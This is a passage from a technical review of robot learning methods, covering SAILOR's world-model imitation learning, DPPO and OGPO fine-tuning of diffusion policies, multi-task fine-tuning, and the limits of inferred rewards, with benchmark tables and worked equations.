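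The third phase runs after every ten rounds of practice. SAILOR takes its 64 latest attempts, computes what its planner would do in each situation, and trains the diffusion policy to copy those actions. This works like DAgger, except that the planner supplies the corrections instead of a person. Jain and colleagues found that SAILOR performed worse without the warm-up, without demonstrations in the world model's training data, or without this copying step.

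### Tests on twelve tasks

Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, with three dataset sizes for each. They trained every method three times and measured success over 50 attempts. The last column of the table gives the practice budget divided by the maximum length of an attempt, which is the fewest attempts that could use up the budget.

| Task | Demonstrations | Practice steps | Practice attempts, at least |
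|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 5, 10, 15 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Put a can in a bin | 10, 15, 20 | 500,000 | 2,500 |
| Fit a square tool into a slot | 50, 75, 100 | 500,000 | 2,500 |
| Open a door | 1, 3, 5 | 100,000 | 500 |
| Stack two blocks | 15, 20, 25 | 300,000 | 2,000 |
| Put bread in a bin | 15, 20, 25 | 300,000 | 1,500 |
| Put cereal in a bin | 20, 25, 30 | 500,000 | 3,333 |
| Fit a round tool into a slot | 25, 50, 75 | 500,000 | 1,667 |
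| Sort bread and a can into bins | 50, 75, 100 | 500,000 | 1,250 |
| Pull a cube to a target | 10, 15, 20 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Poke a cube with a tool | 5, 10, 15 | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Stand a peg upright | 15, 20, 25 | 300,000 | 2,000 |

SAILOR outperformed a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations, on every task and at every dataset size. The gaps were particularly large when there were few demonstrations.

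The researchers also trained diffusion policies on up to 200 demonstrations for the cereal, round-tool and two-object tasks, which is ten, eight and four times the smallest dataset in the table for each task, respectively. Success leveled off after about 100 demonstrations, and even with 200, the policies still trailed SAILOR.

The plateau may not occur with all cloning methods. In Cowling's study of a real robot arm, ACT improved greatly between 50 and 100 demonstrations, while the diffusion policy did not. Jain and colleagues' baseline also executed only the first action of each plan, blended with earlier predictions, whereas Chi and colleagues usually executed eight actions at a time. Jain and colleagues report that blending helped their baseline considerably, but don't compare it with executing several actions at a time.

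They also checked whether the planner would exploit errors in the inferred reward. Performance rose as the planner considered more candidates, up to the 256 used in training, and did not fall with eight times as many. This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild. The planner searches around the cloned plan, and training the reward against the planner's earlier attempts may already have corrected scores that were too high.

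In another test, the cloned policy ran until it failed, then the attempt was rewound to a moment when success was still possible, and SAILOR finished it. The reward distinguished the failed endings from the successful ones, even when a tool narrowly missed its hook after a good grasp. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the reward detects a failure.

### Practice or reward inference?

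Unlike the cloned policies, SAILOR practiced in the environment. On the cereal task, the 20 demonstrations contain at most 3,000 steps, while SAILOR was allowed 500,000 steps of practice. A real robot taking ten actions a second would need about 14 hours for that many steps, not counting the time to reset the scene. SAILOR also does far more computation before each action than the cloned policies do. Its advantage therefore shows the value of combining a reward with interaction and planning, not of reward inference alone.

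Other comparisons have the same weakness. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) plots the performance of its cloned diffusion and flow policies as horizontal lines, because those policies don't improve with more environment steps.

In SAILOR's defense, a cloned policy gains little from practice without some signal of how well it is doing, and reward inference provides that signal without new human input. But other signals exist, such as a label for each successful attempt or DITTO's fixed formula for measuring closeness to a recording. Tests that gave every learner the same practice and varied only the signal would show how much the inferred reward contributes.

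SAILOR's other baseline, DPPO-IRL, does learn from interaction. It infers a reward in the same way as SAILOR but uses it to update the diffusion policy directly, without a world model. It didn't match SAILOR's performance even with five times as much interaction. Since both methods infer a reward, this result is evidence for the value of SAILOR's world model and planner rather than of reward inference.

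It is also unclear whether SAILOR's reward would be useful to another learner. Like GAIL's, it keeps changing as the learner improves, so its final version may be uninformative about a beginner's clumsy behavior. Jain and colleagues did not train a new policy on it, either in the same environment or under different dynamics, so their results are evidence about imitation and recovery but not about transfer.

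The world model has a related limitation, because it is accurate only near situations the expert or the learner has visited. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) addresses this in a similar kind of imitation learning by adding a second policy that explores situations relevant to recovery. Adding the second policy improved imitation and robustness on two sets of simulated tasks with the same amount of interaction.

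### Fine-tuning a diffusion policy with a given reward

Developers can also clone a policy and then improve it with a reward that the environment supplies. Policy gradient methods do this by making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, which requires calculating how likely the action was. This is a problem for diffusion policies because they can arrive at the same action through countless sequences of noise, and a program can't add up all the sequences' probabilities.

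Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, solved this by treating every denoising step as a small decision. Given a noisy action chunk $a^{k+1}$, the next version $a^k$ comes from a bell curve with a known center and width, so its probability is easy to calculate. Their method, DPPO, follows the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \gamma_d^{\,k}\, \hat{A}_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t^k \mid a_t^{k+1}, s_t) \right].$$

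Here $\hat{A}_t$ is the return minus a critic's estimate of it, and $\gamma_d < 1$ gives less weight to the noisier early denoising steps. DPPO applies the gradient through PPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. Fine-tuning only the last few denoising steps is often enough.

Suppose experts pass an obstacle equally often on the left and right, and a barrier then blocks the left side. The cloned policy now fails half the time. With a reward of 1 for getting past, DPPO strengthens the denoising steps that lead to the right side. Ren and colleagues ran a similar test with a simulated arm that had learned two routes through a set of obstacles and earned a reward for only one. DPPO's early trials spread around the demonstrated routes, whereas a policy that added noise only to its final action explored less systematically.

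The benchmarks supplied the rewards in their main tests. In Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the robot earned 1 point for completing the task and nothing otherwise. In furniture assembly, it earned rewards for completing stages. In simulated running, it received a detailed reward at every step.

Policies fine-tuned with DPPO succeeded almost every time on two easier Robomimic tasks and more than 90 percent of the time on Transport, a long task for two arms. Ren and colleagues believed DPPO was the first reinforcement learning algorithm to exceed 50 percent success on Transport. *MoDex* (2026), which applies DPPO to grasping with a robot hand, calls it the primary reinforcement learning method for fine-tuning diffusion policies.

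Ren and colleagues also moved a furniture-assembly policy from the simulator to a real robot without further training, and it succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts. A policy that outputs a single bell curve succeeded 88 percent of the time in simulation, but on the real robot it moved jitterily and failed every attempt. Keeping that policy closer to its cloned version lowered its success rate to 53 percent in simulation but raised it to 50 percent on the real robot.

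A policy can therefore still work after a moderate change in dynamics without retraining. Here, the researchers had prepared for the change by adding noise to the simulated actions to mimic an imperfect motor controller. With only 20 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 56 to 94 percent.

### Getting more out of each trial

DPPO learns only from fresh experience, which makes it expensive in interaction. Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026), in *OGPO*, reduced the cost by separating the two kinds of steps. Moving a robot is slow, but denoising requires only computation. OGPO stores all its experience and uses it to train several critics, which estimate the return from each action. It then goes back to stored situations, generates a group of possible actions for each and compares their scores:

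$$\hat{A}_j = Q(s, a_j) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q(s, a_i).$$

If four candidates score 2, 3, 5 and 6, their average is 4, so OGPO makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. The robot doesn't have to try any of them. OGPO also spreads credit over fewer steps. If a task takes 50 decisions with ten denoising steps each, DPPO has to spread credit over all 500 steps, while OGPO spreads it over ten at a time.

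Patil and colleagues started from cloned policies that succeeded at most half the time, and gave the learner no demonstrations during practice. OGPO+, an improved version of OGPO, brought policies close to full success on difficult manipulation tasks. On two Robomimic tasks, DPPO needed about ten times as long to reach the same success rates. OGPO did less well on simulated-hand tasks with detailed rewards, where a method that adds small learned corrections to a cloned policy did well.

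OGPO also needs a reward from the environment, typically -1 for every step until the task is complete. This looks harmless but can favor haste over reliability. Suppose an attempt ends after 200 steps. A careful policy that always finishes in 100 steps scores -100. A hasty one that finishes in 50 steps 80 percent of the time, and otherwise runs out of time, averages

$$0.8 \times (-50) + 0.2 \times (-200) = -80.$$

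The hasty policy earns a higher reward, although most users would not prefer it. Patil and colleagues saw this tension in practice when OGPO quickly learned to finish sooner while its success rate fluctuated or stopped rising.

The main remedy, OGPO+, adds more cloning by training the policy to imitate its own successful attempts, which pulls it back toward reliable behavior. Another version, OGPO+CA, guards against errors in the critics by changing an action's probability only if the critics' estimates all put the action above average or all put it below. It then uses the most cautious estimate. If three critics rate an action 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 above average, the update uses 0.2. If one of them instead rated it below average, there would be no update. OGPO+CA made a large difference when the policy worked from camera images, where the critics were less accurate.

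Later work has built on OGPO. *QF3* (2026) used OGPO's released code and changed how the policy learns from the critics. Its best version matched or exceeded OGPO+CA's final success rates on three Robomimic tasks. *QF3* also found that keeping the policy close to the cloned one was important for stable training. *VaDar* (2026) builds on OGPO+ for its hardest tasks. Generating as many candidate actions as OGPO does can take too much computation for large vision-language-action models, so *OVOGO* (2026) adapts OGPO to train them on stored data with less computation per update.

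### Practicing many tasks at once

Fine-tuning a robot policy on one task may not help it with others. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a general-purpose robot policy on many tasks together, then tested it on tasks left out of the fine-tuning.

The comparison covered three ways of using the robot's experience. The first continued cloning, but only from the robot's successful attempts. The second left the policy unchanged and used a critic to pick the best of several proposed actions. The third, OGPO, trained the policy on the critic's scores.

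When the practice tasks were varied enough, all three methods improved performance on new tasks to some degree. The methods with a critic improved it considerably more than cloning from successes did, and OGPO did best. The gains extended to new scenes and new types of objects, and they depended on practice tasks that required different solutions.

Cloning from successes is close to the comparison missing from SAILOR's tests, because it lets a cloned policy benefit from practice. The result suggests that learning how good each action is helps beyond the practice itself. But the researchers supplied rewards or success labels for all three methods, so the result doesn't show that an inferred reward would work as well. Testing on new objects is also different from testing on new dynamics.

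### Replacing the given reward

DPPO-IRL is the most direct example of replacing a given reward with an inferred one. It runs DPPO with a reward learned from demonstrations instead of the benchmark's reward. Jain and colleagues compared it with SAILOR but not with DPPO on the true reward, so it is unknown how much the substitution hurts performance. *FM-IRL* (2025) also uses generative models in reward inference, building the reward with flow matching.

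The inferred reward is attractive in practice because it needs no labels for success. A cloned policy that never succeeds also can't learn from a reward given only for completing the task. SAILOR's reward scores every state, so it might help such a policy make progress.

The disadvantage is that a reward for resembling the expert may only lead back to the expert's behavior. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) fine-tunes flow models with this kind of reward. As in AIRL, the reward is a classifier's log-odds. If the classifier is perfect, this equals $\log(q/p)$, where $q$ is the probability of a sample in the data and $p$ its probability under the original model. Fine-tuning also penalizes departures from the original model. If that penalty is the KL divergence with a weight of 1, the best new model is

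$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p\, \exp\left(\log \frac{q}{p}\right) = q.$$

Suppose experts pass the obstacle on each side half the time, but a badly trained policy goes left 80 percent of the time. The reward is $\ln(0.5/0.8) = -0.47$ for going left and $\ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92$ for going right, and fine-tuning restores the even split. It would still restore the even split if a barrier now blocked the left side, whereas DPPO with a reward for getting past the obstacle would learn to go right.

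SAILOR's reward might work better with the barrier because it scores the states that actions lead to, and no demonstration shows a robot stuck in front of a barrier. But it could also penalize a detour that no expert took. Jain and colleagues tested whether SAILOR could recover from its policy's own mistakes, not whether it could handle this kind of change in the environment.
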